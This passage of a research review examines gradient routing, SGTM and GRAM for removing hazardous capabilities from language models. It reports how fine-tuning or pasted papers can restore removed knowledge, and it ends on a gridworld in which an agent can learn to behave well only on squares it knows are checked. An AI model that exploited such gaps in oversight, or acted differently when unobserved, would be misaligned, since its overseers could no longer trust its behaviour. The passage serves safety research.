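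In one test, an attacker had put a hidden mark on some pictures, and the developers had identified about half of the corrupted ones. Before the procedure, the network gave the attacker's chosen answer for 99% of marked pictures. Afterwards, the original neurons alone gave that answer for about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. Schoepf and colleagues didn't test language models, where the unwanted material is seldom as distinct as a mark on a picture.

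### Knowledge that doesn't come apart

Deletion works best when the unwanted ability has little in common with the rest of what the model learned. Ghosal and colleagues showed this with two kinds of memorised text. They repeated 100 children's stories 128 times each during training, and in a second run they attached a string of random tokens to each repeated story. They then searched the trained models for the neurons responsible for the memorisation and deleted them.

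The better of their two search methods removed the random strings very effectively, with little damage. It worked poorly on the ordinary stories, because a memorised story uses the same grammar and vocabulary as any other story. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that gradient descent won't store such a story separately if it can reuse features the network already uses for general language. Better search tools might therefore not be enough to find a separate module after ordinary training.

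Routing during training can counter this tendency, but it can't make two subjects independent. In the Wikipedia study, the weak filter removed only biology articles, yet the model did 7% worse on the compute measure in medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Some of a model's medical knowledge evidently comes from biology articles. A model trained with SGTM did 38% worse on those subjects. It's hard to tell how much of the difference came from removing biology contained in medical articles, which a developer would want, and how much came from removing useful medical knowledge that happened to end up in the designated parameters.

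None of these tests directly measures whether the model can work out some of the deleted biology from the chemistry and medicine it keeps. The same problem arises in security, because researchers who find software flaws use largely the same skills as hackers.

### Information in the prompt and tests of real tasks

Even after a module is deleted, a user could also supply the missing knowledge by pasting a technical paper into the prompt and asking the model to explain or adapt it. The model could do this with the general reading and reasoning skills that the developer deliberately kept. Shilov and colleagues cite work showing that data filtering has this weakness, and they expect SGTM to share it. They present SGTM as one safeguard among several, so a developer would still need to monitor what people ask the model to do.

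High loss also may not mean that the model can't carry out dangerous tasks. Shilov and colleagues did not use WMDP, a standard test of hazardous knowledge, because their models were too small for the scores to be very informative. Average loss is an imperfect substitute. Suppose ten tokens in a 1,000-token description of a laboratory procedure state the critical quantities. If a deletion raises the loss by 1 on each of the other 990 tokens and leaves it unchanged on those ten, the average rises by 0.99, but the model still predicts the quantities as well as before. A token-by-token plot wouldn't reveal this either, unless someone had marked which tokens matter.

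The forget data in the Wikipedia study was also probably more common than hazardous material is in real training data. With fewer labelled examples, the designated parameters would have less to learn from. Larger models may also need fewer stray examples to acquire an ability. Neither effect shows up in the study's 254-million-parameter model, which trained on thousands of clearly labelled biology articles.

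## Can one network hold several capabilities that are switched on and off separately?

A single network can hold several capabilities in separate modules, and switching off a module makes the network about as bad at that module's subject as a network that never trained on it. Roland and colleagues showed this with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), small modules attached to a shared core. They tested models of up to 5 billion parameters, but only on predicting text. A simpler method did about as well when every training example had a label.

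GRAM is meant for access control. A vetted biosecurity laboratory may need a model that knows advanced virology, while everyone else gets the same model without that knowledge. With data filtering, the developer has to train and run a separate model for each combination of capabilities. With GRAM, the developer trains one model and then sets the switches for each customer. A prompt can't turn a module on, because the switches don't depend on the input text. But anyone who obtains all the parameters gets every module, so a developer has to delete the restricted modules before publishing the model.

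### The core and its modules

In GRAM, each feedforward layer has a large core and one small module for each restricted domain. The layer's output is

y = E₁(x) + m₂·E₂(x) + … + m_N·E_N(x)

E₁ is the core, which always runs. The other Eᵢ are the modules. The switches mᵢ, each 1 or 0, replace a learned router. The core also includes the attention layers, the embeddings and everything else that the domains share. In the 800-million-parameter model, the core has 6,400 neurons in each layer and each module has 640.

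The core always learns from a batch of general text, and core robustness is the probability that a randomly chosen module also runs and learns from it. A restricted domain's module always learns from a batch in that domain, and auxiliary spread is the probability that the core also learns from it. A third setting, the auxiliary factor, controls how often batches from the restricted domains appear relative to their share of the data.

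For the 800-million-parameter model, core robustness was 0.2, auxiliary spread was 0.5, and the auxiliary factor was 3 for most domains. With these settings, about 800 of every 1,000 batches of general text run through the core alone, and about 50 run through the core and the virology module. All virology batches update the virology module, and about half also update the core. Virology made up only 0.25% of the data, so under these settings its module trained on about six batches of general text for every batch of virology. The module still specialised, presumably because the core already predicted general text well and left it little to learn there.

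The core and each module also have a separate optimiser. When a module isn't supposed to learn from a batch, the program skips its optimiser, so momentum from earlier batches can't change its parameters.

### The compute ratio

A rise of 0.1 in the loss may be trivial for one subject and serious for another. Roland and colleagues therefore convert losses into training time. They measure an ordinary model's loss on each subject about 100 times during training, and fit the curve

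L(s) = A·(s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. Inverting the curve gives the step at which the ordinary model reached any particular loss. The compute ratio is that step divided by the step for the ordinary model's own final loss, so 0.6 means the loss it had after 60% of its training.

Small differences in loss can produce large differences in the ratio. Suppose s₀ is 0, α is 0.1, and the ordinary model has a final loss of 3.00. A model with a loss of 3.16 then has a ratio of (3.00/3.16)¹⁰, or about 0.6. The curve has no lower limit, so a model with a lower loss than the ordinary one has a ratio above 1.

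The comparison is with an ordinary model partway through training. Training programs usually shrink the step size towards the end, which lowers the loss further, but in this run that happened only in the last 10%. A complete run of 60% of the length would probably have reached a lower loss than the ordinary model had at its 60% mark. The ratios are also not directly comparable with Shilov and colleagues' compute figures, which came from finished models of several sizes.

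### What the settings trade off

Raising auxiliary spread improves performance but weakens isolation. On children's stories, raising it from 0 to 1 increased the ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 on retained topics and from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics. The ratio was still higher on retained topics at 1, even though the core learned from every batch.

Core robustness determines whether the core works equally well with and without the modules. When it was set to 0, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with all modules off but only 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never run on general stories. Between 0.4 and 0.8, both scores were about 0.93. At 1, some module was always running during training, and the core scored only 0.79 with all modules off. Ghosal and colleagues found the same dependence between neurons that learn from different examples.

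### Five profiles of a story model

The first experiment used the two million children's stories in 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four topics their own modules, trained a 26-million-parameter model, and compared it with five filtered models. One filtered model was trained only on the other 44 topics, and each of the remaining four was trained on those 44 plus one of the four topics. The table gives Roland and colleagues' compute ratios for the four topics.

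| Topic | Filtered model that never trained on it | GRAM, all modules off | GRAM, topic's module on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deadline or time limit | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Alien encounters | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Bygone eras | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Cultural traditions | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

GRAM's results closely match those of filtering, even where filtering has little effect. A model can evidently learn almost everything it needs for stories about bygone eras from other stories, so turning that topic on or off makes almost no difference.

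The models still write coherent stories after a module is removed, unlike the models trained with Expand, Route, Ablate. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes to a strange whirring noise outside his home. With the alien module on, GRAM continues the story with a small glowing alien in the yard. With it off, Samuel sees tiny silver robots working in the fields. The filtered model also writes about a robot.

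Roland and colleagues then increased the number of modules from 4 to 20 while keeping restricted topics at 20% of training. The ratios stayed near 0.9 on general stories and retained topics. On removed topics they ranged from about 0.65 to 0.74 and tended to rise as each module's share of the data shrank.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The larger experiment used 16 billion tokens of general web text, program code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four restricted domains. Three of the domains consisted of papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. The fourth was code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The general text included ordinary scientific papers in the same format, so a model couldn't score well on virology just by learning that format.

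Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with data filtering, low-rank adapters (LoRA), full fine-tuning and MaxEnt. LoRA leaves a trained weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that a layer computes Wx + BAx. For a matrix of 1,600 by 6,400 numbers and a rank of 128, the adapter has 128 × (1,600 + 6,400) parameters, a tenth as many as W. They trained a model only on general text, froze it, then trained one adapter per domain on a mixture of that domain and general text. Full fine-tuning starts from the same kind of general model but updates a complete copy for each domain. MaxEnt is a form of unlearning that trains a finished model to make its predictions on forget data as uncertain as possible.

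The compute ratios in the table are averages over the five profiles. The last column shows results after fine-tuning each model on half a million tokens from the removed domain, about 1.3% of that domain's training data.

| Method | General text | Retained domains | Removed domains | Removed domains after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
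| Low-rank adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Full fine-tuning performed similarly to GRAM and the adapters, but it leaves the developer with five models to run, as do data filtering and MaxEnt. Data filtering also used five times as much training compute as any other method.

Filtering scored low on retained domains. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's higher score to transfer between the domains, but how the training programs grouped the data probably matters too. A large run adds up the gradients of several small batches before each update. For the ordinary model, those batches mixed different kinds of text, while the other runs used a single kind for each update. In a check at 200 million parameters, an ordinary model trained on a single kind of text per update scored only 0.76 on the restricted domains. GRAM compensated for this by drawing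 on those domains three or four times as often.

Scores for removed domains also vary widely around the average. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. The overall average implies about 0.7 for virology when its own module is off. A customer without access to the cybersecurity module would get a model that predicts security papers as well as an ordinary model three-quarters of the way through training. Adapters did little better, at 0.72. The cybersecurity set includes papers on networking and operating systems, and a model can probably learn much of that from general text and code.

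Fine-tuning undid most of MaxEnt's removal, so the knowledge must still have been in the parameters. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reached a similar conclusion about most of the unlearning methods they tested on cybersecurity. The pattern of losses before fine-tuning doesn't show that the knowledge remains. Roland and colleagues found that, in sample sentences, both switching off a GRAM module and applying MaxEnt raised the loss on specialist words such as "latency" and "fission" and hardly changed it on ordinary ones.

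GRAM regained more than filtering did (0.09 against 0.05), so it seems slightly less resistant. Half a million tokens is also a small amount of data for an attacker. Even matching filtering's resistance may not be enough. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that filtering was effective and selective in protein models but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

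### Do the modules need gradient routing?

With complete labels, the LoRA adapters removed slightly more of the targeted capabilities than GRAM did, regained less under fine-tuning, and were about equal on everything else. They also need only a model trained on filtered text, with no special pretraining program. In an earlier abstract, Roland and colleagues called GRAM "gradient-routed mixture-of-experts" and claimed that it preserves capabilities better than LoRA. In the later paper, they present the two as close competitors in the main experiment.

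The difference between them comes from how the modules are trained rather than from their type. At 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues tried GRAM with low-rank adapters as its modules, and trained ordinary GRAM-style modules on a model that had already been trained and frozen. Changing the type of module made little difference under either training method.

This experiment suits adapters, since each domain had little data and the models trained on it only once. Adapters may lack the capacity to absorb a much larger domain. Roland and colleagues cite work that suggests this but did not test it themselves.

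### Several modules at once

GRAM did better than adapters when half the training labels were missing and when several modules ran together. Four switches allow 2⁴ = 16 profiles, and a hospital might want virology and nuclear physics but not the rest. However, training never runs more than one module on a labelled batch, so it isn't obvious that the modules should work in combination. Roland and colleagues compared how the 800-million-parameter models performed with only the virology module on and with all four on.

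| Text | GRAM, virology only | GRAM, all four | Adapters, virology only | Adapters, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Virology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Lisp | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

Switching on all four adapters lowered the ratio by almost a fifth on general text and virology. GRAM's ratio fell much less, but it still dropped from 0.96 to 0.90 on general text, so the paper's claim that "the capabilities combine cleanly" is a bit too strong.

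It isn't clear why GRAM's modules combine better than separate adapters. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that separate adapters each learn the same correction. Suppose the frozen model outputs 1.0 on some general text where the target is 1.2. Each adapter also trains on general text, so each learns to add 0.2. Any one adapter alone gives the right answer, but all four together give 1.8. In GRAM, the core keeps learning alongside the modules and can supply the missing 0.2 itself, so the modules may not each need to add it.

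The published results cover six of the sixteen profiles, those with no module, one module or all four. Results for the other ten, which have two or three modules, would probably fall in between.

A module can also run at partial strength. Roland and colleagues multiplied one module's output by a weight between 0 and 1. Performance on the module's domain rose steadily with the weight, while performance on general text stayed flat. The same was true of adapters. A developer could in principle give a customer only part of a model's virology capability, but it's hard to say what a weight of 0.85 would allow someone to do.

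### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Methods that work in small models often fail in large ones, so Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes. The training text grew with the model, from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens, with the restricted domains always at 1% of the general text. They report results only for the profile that keeps virology and removes the other three domains. The results at 2 billion parameters and above come from single runs.

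| Parameters | Removed, filtering | Removed, GRAM | After fine-tuning, filtering | After fine-tuning, GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

GRAM stays close to filtering throughout, and so do adapters, which ended at 0.41 and 0.44. Roland and colleagues suspect that the ratios fall because a small model mostly learns general features of language, which any text can teach, while a large one also learns specialist material found only in the removed domain. If so, removal should keep getting more effective relative to an ordinary model as models grow. But the ratio barely moved between 2 and 5 billion parameters, and single runs aren't enough to tell whether it is levelling off.

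The improvement under fine-tuning is partly due to the test's design, which gives the attacker half a million tokens regardless of model size. That is about a fifth of the text the smallest model would see on a domain in ordinary training, but only about 0.2% for the largest model. A real attacker would presumably collect more text for a larger model.

A more basic problem with using these ratios to measure safety is that misuse depends on what a model can do, not on how much better an unrestricted version would have been. The ordinary model also improves with size, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that larger models are still better at the removed domains in absolute terms. A ratio of 0.42 at 5 billion parameters corresponds to about 16 times the compute of the whole 800-million-parameter run.

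The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model's virology result doesn't fit the trend. With its virology module on, the model scored 1.51 on virology, while filtering scored 1.01 and adapters 1.05. Roland and colleagues trace this to how they grouped small batches. In the smaller GRAM models, each update used one kind of text, which weakened the modules' training, so the team oversampled the restricted domains. At 5 billion parameters, they mixed the small batches so that each update used more than one kind of text, but they kept the oversampling. In their check at 200 million parameters, without oversampling, mixing raised GRAM's score on retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11. The explanation is convincing, but their estimate that a corrected run would score close to filtering is still a guess.

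### What happens after pretraining?

These models are all pretrained text predictors. To turn one into an assistant, developers fine-tune it on example conversations (instruction tuning) and then usually apply reinforcement learning. Roland and colleagues don't know whether these later stages would strengthen or weaken the separation. This is the most important gap in the evidence, since almost every model the public uses has been through them.

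Erosion could happen in at least two ways. If the developer runs all the modules during instruction tuning, the core may learn to depend on them, as it did when core robustness was 1. The later training data may also contain restricted material, such as worked answers to virology questions, and the core would learn from it.

Freezing the core would prevent both, but may not be practical. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) describes a method that trains a separate expert for each domain through all the stages of post-training. Earlier methods of this kind froze all the shared parameters, but this one had to adapt the shared layers to accommodate the changes in behaviour during instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer could instead keep routing gradients in the later stages. Hu, Ward and colleagues did this with adapters during reinforcement learning in *Reducing Reward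 Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026), although only in small models and for a different purpose.

GRAM also requires the developer to choose the restricted domains before pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to avoid this by adding new experts to an already trained mixture-of-experts model and using selective gradient masking to move hazardous knowledge into them. After deleting those experts, the method applies a light round of RMU to remove the hazardous knowledge that remains in the original parameters. The move is therefore incomplete, and fine-tuning quickly reversed RMU in Shilov and colleagues' experiment.

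GRAM's experiments all measure only loss, so nobody knows how a removal affects practical tasks. A user could also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. A commenter on Roland and colleagues' post about the work argues that the developer of a closed model could notice this, but a model that anyone can download has no such protection.

### Has anyone used it?

No developer appears to have reported using GRAM in a production model. Roland and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic had not applied GRAM to its production models. Later that month, Anthropic cited the research in a published position on open-weights models (models whose parameters anyone can download). AE Studio (2026), which led the work, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that there "may be promising methods" for making such models safer, including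 GRAM.

The closest reported practice is data filtering. According to The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI removed hacking-related material from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its parameters. The material was in the reinforcement learning tasks as well as the text, so modules that separate knowledge only during pretraining would not have isolated it. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the filtering.

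## What happens when only part of the data is labelled?

When some of the forget data has no label, gradient routing removes much more of a capability than data filtering does. Three studies found this in small language models with labels missing at random. The usual explanation is absorption, in which unlabelled examples mostly train the part of the network that labelled examples have already specialised. The evidence for absorption is weaker than the evidence for the result itself. Gradient routing's advantage may also shrink when labels are missing for a systematic reason.

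A classifier that catches nearly all of the target data can also flag a lot of harmless data. Shilov and colleagues cite one that caught 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of the text it flagged was hazardous. Filtering with it removed over 8% of the training data.

### Absorption with two weights

Suppose a network's output is y = w₁ + w₂, and the developer will keep w₁ and delete w₂. Both weights start at 0, every forget example has a target of 2, the loss is ½(y − 2)², and the step size is 0.5. The gradient for each weight is then y − 2.

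The first example has a label, so routing lets it update only w₂. The output is 0 and the gradient is −2, so w₂ becomes 0.5 × 2 = 1. The next example has no label, so it updates both weights. The output is now 1 and the gradient is −1, so the weights become 0.5 and 1.5. The output is then 2, which is the target, so the weights stop changing. Deleting w₂ leaves an output of 0.5, a quarter of what the network learned.

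This works only because w₂ is active while the network processes the unlabelled example. If unlabelled examples ran through w₁ alone, as they do with DEMix's sealed-off experts, the error on them would start at 2 no matter how much w₂ had learned. With repeated examples, w₁ would rise to 1, then 1.5, and eventually 2, learning the whole behaviour. Filtering has the same result, because it discards the labelled examples and trains the model on the unlabelled ones.

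In practice, labelled and unlabelled examples arrive mixed together. If a fraction p of them have labels and the steps are very small, w₁ moves 1 − p times as far as w₂ and ends at

w₁ = 2(1 − p)/(2 − p)

This comes to 0.18 with 90% of the labels, 0.67 with half of them, and 0.95 with 10%. With filtering, w₁ ends at 2 unless every example has a label.

The example makes routing look better than it should, though, because its two parts are the same size. The largest bilingual model that Shilov and colleagues trained had 31 feedforward neurons to keep for every one to delete. With 31 weights to keep, one to delete and 80% of the labels, the same calculation leaves 1.72 of the 2 in the kept weights. Deleting a small region therefore removes much only if that region receives more than its proportional share of each update.

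A weight's gradient is proportional to the activity that the weight multiplies. Suppose labelled Spanish text has created a feature in the designated region with a value of 3 on Spanish text, while a typical feature elsewhere has a value of 1. The weight on the Spanish feature then gets three times the gradient of a weight on a typical feature. The change in that weight is multiplied by the activity again, so it corrects the output nine times as much.

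Ward and colleagues treat the smaller error and the larger share as separate mechanisms and use "absorption" only for the larger share. Cloud and colleagues originally focused on the smaller error. In their account, labelled data creates features that are useful for a broader task. These features also help with related unlabelled data, so the rest of the network has less to learn. They add that the unlabelled data may also strengthen those features.

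### Tree stories with missing labels

Cloud and colleagues tested partial labelling with the 28-million-parameter model from which they removed stories about trees and forests. About 80,000 of its 400,000 training stories were forget data. They labelled only some of these and treated the rest as ordinary stories, but kept the test stories correctly labelled. They trained at least five models for each setting.

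The experiment compared Expand, Route, Ablate with data filtering, the unlearning method RMU, and a DEMix model with one expert for tree stories and another for everything else. For each method, it measured how much the loss on tree stories rose after removal, and how much of that rise remained after fine-tuning on 64 tree stories.

Expand, Route, Ablate did best on both measures whenever some labels were missing. The problem with filtering is that missing even a tenth of the tree stories leaves about 8,000 of them in the training data, which is plenty for a small model to learn what a tree is.

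DEMix failed whenever some tree stories were unlabelled, because deleting the tree expert then made the model better at tree stories. With half of the labels, for example, the tree expert would train on about 40,000 stories. The other expert would train on about 360,000, including 40,000 about trees, so it would see as many tree stories and far more ordinary English.

This contrast supports absorption, since DEMix's experts never process a story together. But it doesn't isolate absorption, because Expand, Route, Ablate also used negative mask weights, which train the original neurons against the routed words. In the two-weight example, with a mask of −0.75 on w₁, the labelled example would push w₁ to −0.75, and the unlabelled example would then raise it to only 0.125, compared with 0.5 under an ordinary block. Some of the advantage over filtering may come from labelled stories undoing what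 the model learned from unlabelled ones, rather than from absorption.

The method also made the model worse at ordinary stories, in proportion to how much data it routed. A developer who found more of the tree stories would remove more, but the model would do worse on other stories. This also complicates the comparison, because the measures subtract each model's loss before removal, which accounts for weaknesses it already had but not for general damage caused by the deletion.

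Routing resisted fine-tuning best only when some labels were missing. With complete labels, filtering resisted it best. RMU produced the highest loss immediately after removal in that case, but fine-tuning reversed most of the increase. Applying RMU after Expand, Route, Ablate resisted fine-tuning better than either method alone.

### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues ran a cleaner test with selective gradient masking (SGTM), which blocks the gradient to the kept parameters without reversing it. They used a language model to translate English children's stories into Spanish, trained a 64-million-parameter model on both versions, and then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. In each layer, they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feedforward neurons for Spanish. They let both languages update the token embeddings, because many tokens in the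 Spanish stories never occur in the English ones.

When all the Spanish stories were labelled, they were all forget data. A quarter of the English stories were in the retain set, which was used to train the network with the Spanish parameters switched off, and the rest were unlabelled. The experiment then imitated a classifier that misses some Spanish by moving a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled set.

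At every tested rate of missing labels, SGTM had a higher loss on Spanish than filtering did. It also beat the original activation-masking method of Cloud and colleagues. Filtering got much worse as soon as a few Spanish stories were left in the training data, while both routing methods declined more slowly. On English, SGTM did better than the original method but worse than filtering.

Missing 1% of the Spanish leaves about 7 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. SGTM still almost matched the Spanish loss of a model trained with a perfect filter. Its English was only about as good as that of a model 80% of the way through training with a filter that caught 99% of the Spanish. But at any given level of English, SGTM had a higher Spanish loss than that filtered model, so its Spanish loss can't be explained by it being a weaker model overall.

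Classifiers also mislabel some English stories as Spanish. Filtering discards these stories, and SGTM uses them to train only the parameters it will delete, so the final model doesn't learn from them under either method. Shilov and colleagues varied the rates of both false alarms and missed Spanish. SGTM did worse than filtering on English, but the gap shrank as the classifier became less accurate. SGTM removed Spanish more effectively, especially when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish text. Filtering could match SGTM's removal only when the classifier caught all of it.

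### Measuring leakage

A high loss on Spanish doesn't directly show how much the kept parameters learned from the unlabelled stories. Shilov and colleagues therefore converted the loss into an amount of text. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, which gave a curve relating Spanish text to Spanish loss. They then found the point on the curve that matched an SGTM model after deletion:

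leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens SGTM trained on

When 20% of the Spanish data had no label, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is the ratio of the second number to the first, 965,000/144,000,000, or about 0.0067. This means that 1,000 unlabelled tokens had about as much effect on the kept parameters as seven tokens would have on an ordinary model. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because any data it misses becomes ordinary training data.

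This is a ratio of amounts of text, though, so the model may have kept more than 0.67% of its ability in Spanish. A model learns far more from the first million tokens in a language than from the hundredth million. If every doubling of the text lowered the loss by the same amount, a model trained on 965,000 tokens would miss only about seven of those reductions compared with one trained on 144 million.

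The figure may also be too low, because Shilov and colleagues calculated leakage without the correction they apply elsewhere for tokens that become extremely unlikely after deletion. They left it out to keep the comparison between model sizes simple.

Leakage fell consistently as the models grew from 8 to 18, 34 and 64 million parameters. In the largest, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish data had no label. At every size, the designated region was one attention head and 64 feedforward neurons per layer. Those 64 neurons made up an eighth of the layer's feedforward neurons in the smallest model and a thirty-second in the largest, so the improvement didn't come from setting aside a larger share of the network.

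Shilov and colleagues consider this trend encouraging for larger models. They contrast it with research on data poisoning, in which the number of bad examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. But if the absolute number matters, a falling leakage rate may not be enough. The largest model trained for about eight times as many steps as the smallest, with the same batch size, so at a given percentage of missing labels it saw about eight times as much unlabelled Spanish. Leakage would have to fall by a factor of eight just to keep the equivalent amount of text constant. The trend also covers only an eightfold range of very small models.

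### Half the labels missing in GRAM

Roland and colleagues tested missing labels on the more realistic text from their main experiment, which mixes general text with four restricted domains. They removed the labels from half of the data and trained 400-million-parameter models. For filtering and low-rank adapters, they treated the unlabelled half as general text. In GRAM, the core and all four modules processed every unlabelled batch and learned from it.

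An ordinary model has a compute ratio of 1. With all its modules off, GRAM scored 0.60 on the restricted domains, while filtering and adapters both scored 0.85, so those two methods had removed very little. GRAM scored 0.96 on general text, compared with 0.99 without routing.

GRAM's core learned from every unlabelled batch and from about half of the labelled batches in the restricted domains, while the filtered model learned only from the unlabelled batches. GRAM's core trained on more virology than the filtered model did, but was worse at it once the modules were turned off. Running the modules alongside the core must have made a difference, because withholding text from the core can't explain this result.

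To get this result with GRAM, Roland and colleagues had to reduce the core to 95% of the ordinary feedforward width and each module from 10% to 1.25%. They don't explain why. One plausible reason is that the modules now learned from half of all the general text, and larger modules might have learned general abilities that the model would lose when those modules were deleted.

The experiment also leaves open whether access can be controlled one module at a time. All four modules ran together on unlabelled virology papers, so some virology may have ended up in the cybersecurity module. A customer with access to cybersecurity but not virology would then still get some of it. The experiment couldn't detect this because it tested only the profile with every module off.

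### Does absorption explain the results?

The size of the modules is indirect evidence that labelled examples change how unlabelled ones train the network. GRAM's four modules together had only 5% of the feedforward neurons. If unlabelled text had trained each part of the network in proportion to its size, deleting the modules would have removed very little of what the network learned from that text. Likewise, when Cloud and colleagues trained a network without routing, deleting the added neurons had almost no effect.

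Shilov and colleagues looked for this change directly in the gradients. They ran a bilingual model on Spanish and English test stories with no masking and calculated |∇θ|/|θ| for each story, separately for the designated parameters and the kept ones. This ratio is the size of the gradient divided by the size of the parameters, so it measures how strongly a story would change each group of parameters relative to the group's current size.

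Spanish stories produced much larger relative gradients in the designated parameters than English stories did. They also produced larger relative gradients in the designated parameters than in the kept parameters. In the kept parameters, English stories produced only slightly larger gradients than Spanish stories, although leakage was so low that one might expect Spanish stories to hardly change these parameters.

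Part of the problem is that relative gradients don't measure how the total gradient is split between the designated and kept parameters. Suppose the designated parameters have a total size of 10 and a relative gradient of 0.05, while the kept ones have a total size of 100 and a relative gradient of 0.01. The designated parameters then get a gradient of 0.5, and the kept ones get a larger gradient of 1.

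Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. Updates from different Spanish stories might partly cancel out in the kept parameters, or these parameters might learn to supply information that only the Spanish neurons use, which would be useless once those neurons are deleted. Neither possibility has been tested. The measurements also come from a model trained with complete labels, so they show where unlabelled stories would change a network that is already well separated. They don't show how the separation forms when labels are missing from the start.

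Roland and colleagues also attribute GRAM's result to absorption, but they say they have not directly investigated whether this explanation holds up. Ward and colleagues did not find the bilingual model's strong separation in gradient sizes in exploratory runs in toy environments. Absorption is still the best available explanation, but a developer would be wiser to rely on the measured removal than on the proposed mechanism.

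### Labels that are missing for a reason

All three studies hid labels without regard to what the text was about. The labelled and unlabelled Spanish stories were therefore similar, and what the designated parameters learned from one was useful for the other. Real classifiers, however, miss some kinds of text more than others. One trained on research papers might catch nearly every virology article in a journal but miss a forum post that describes the same procedure in slang.

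In a variation on the two-weight example, suppose labelled journal articles have taught the designated part to supply 1.8 of the target of 2 on any other journal article. An unlabelled article then leaves an error of 0.2, and the kept part, if it is the same size, learns half of that, or 0.1. On unlabelled forum slang, the designated part might supply only 0.4, leaving an error of 1.6, so the kept part would learn 0.8, eight times as much. The designated features would also respond less strongly to slang, so they would receive a smaller share of each update.

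There is some evidence that absorption extends beyond the labelled kind of text. Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 virology words to one part of the model, and deleting that part also made the model worse at the rest of the virology text. The gap in the labels was systematic, since every other word was unlabelled. But those other words came from the same passages as the routed ones, so they were much more closely related to the labelled text than slang is to journal writing.

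The Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues is closer to a realistic case. Each article had a single topic label, so the biology in an article classed as medicine was always unlabelled. The model trained with SGTM ended with a higher loss on biology than the model trained with the weak filter, although both trained on the same medical articles. But the test used articles labelled as biology, so it doesn't show how well the SGTM model still predicts the biology in medical articles. Nobody knows how much unlabelled biology there was, so leakage can't be calculated either.

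The results with random gaps suggest that a developer should label only the text that the classifier is sure about and leave doubtful cases unlabelled. Fewer harmless documents would then be mislabelled as hazardous and train only the parameters that will be deleted. Absorption would still direct most of the learning from missed hazardous documents into those parameters. However, doubtful cases tend to differ from clear ones, so the leakage of 0.02 measured with 40% of labels missing at random may not hold when the doubtful cases are the unlabelled ones. A better test would hide labels by type, for example by leaving every Spanish story about animals unlabelled, and then measure how well the model predicts such stories after deletion.

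## Can routed gradients steer an agent that is only sometimes checked?

In a small simulated world, gradient routing can steer an agent with far fewer checks than the other methods tested. Cloud and colleagues' experiment combines it with a mixture-of-experts layer. Missing labels are a more serious problem here than in the text experiments, because the agent can tell in advance which outcomes the developer can check. A later reproduction found that a simple change to ordinary training removes much of routing's advantage.

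### The grid and its flags

The world is a 5 × 5 grid. At the start of each episode, the program puts the agent on a random square, and a diamond and a ghost on two others. The agent moves one square north, south, east or west at each step. The episode ends when it reaches the diamond or the ghost, or after 32 steps. The developer wants the agent to go to the diamond and not the ghost.

The diamond's square and the ghost's square each have a flag that is independently on with probability p. If the agent ends on a square with its flag on (a checked square), the training program records whether it reached the diamond or the ghost. If the flag is off, the program records only that the agent reached one of the two. The agent always sees both objects and both flags, so it can learn to behave well only on checked squares.

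Cloud and colleagues present this as a small model of scalable oversight, the problem of training a capable system when reliable labels are scarce. The flags represent any clue a model could use to predict whether its overseers can evaluate what it does.

### Can a reward specify the goal?

According to Cloud and colleagues, no reward function can specify the desired behaviour in this world. The reward can depend only on what the training program records, which is one of four outcomes: the agent reached nothing, an unchecked square, a checked diamond or a checked ghost.

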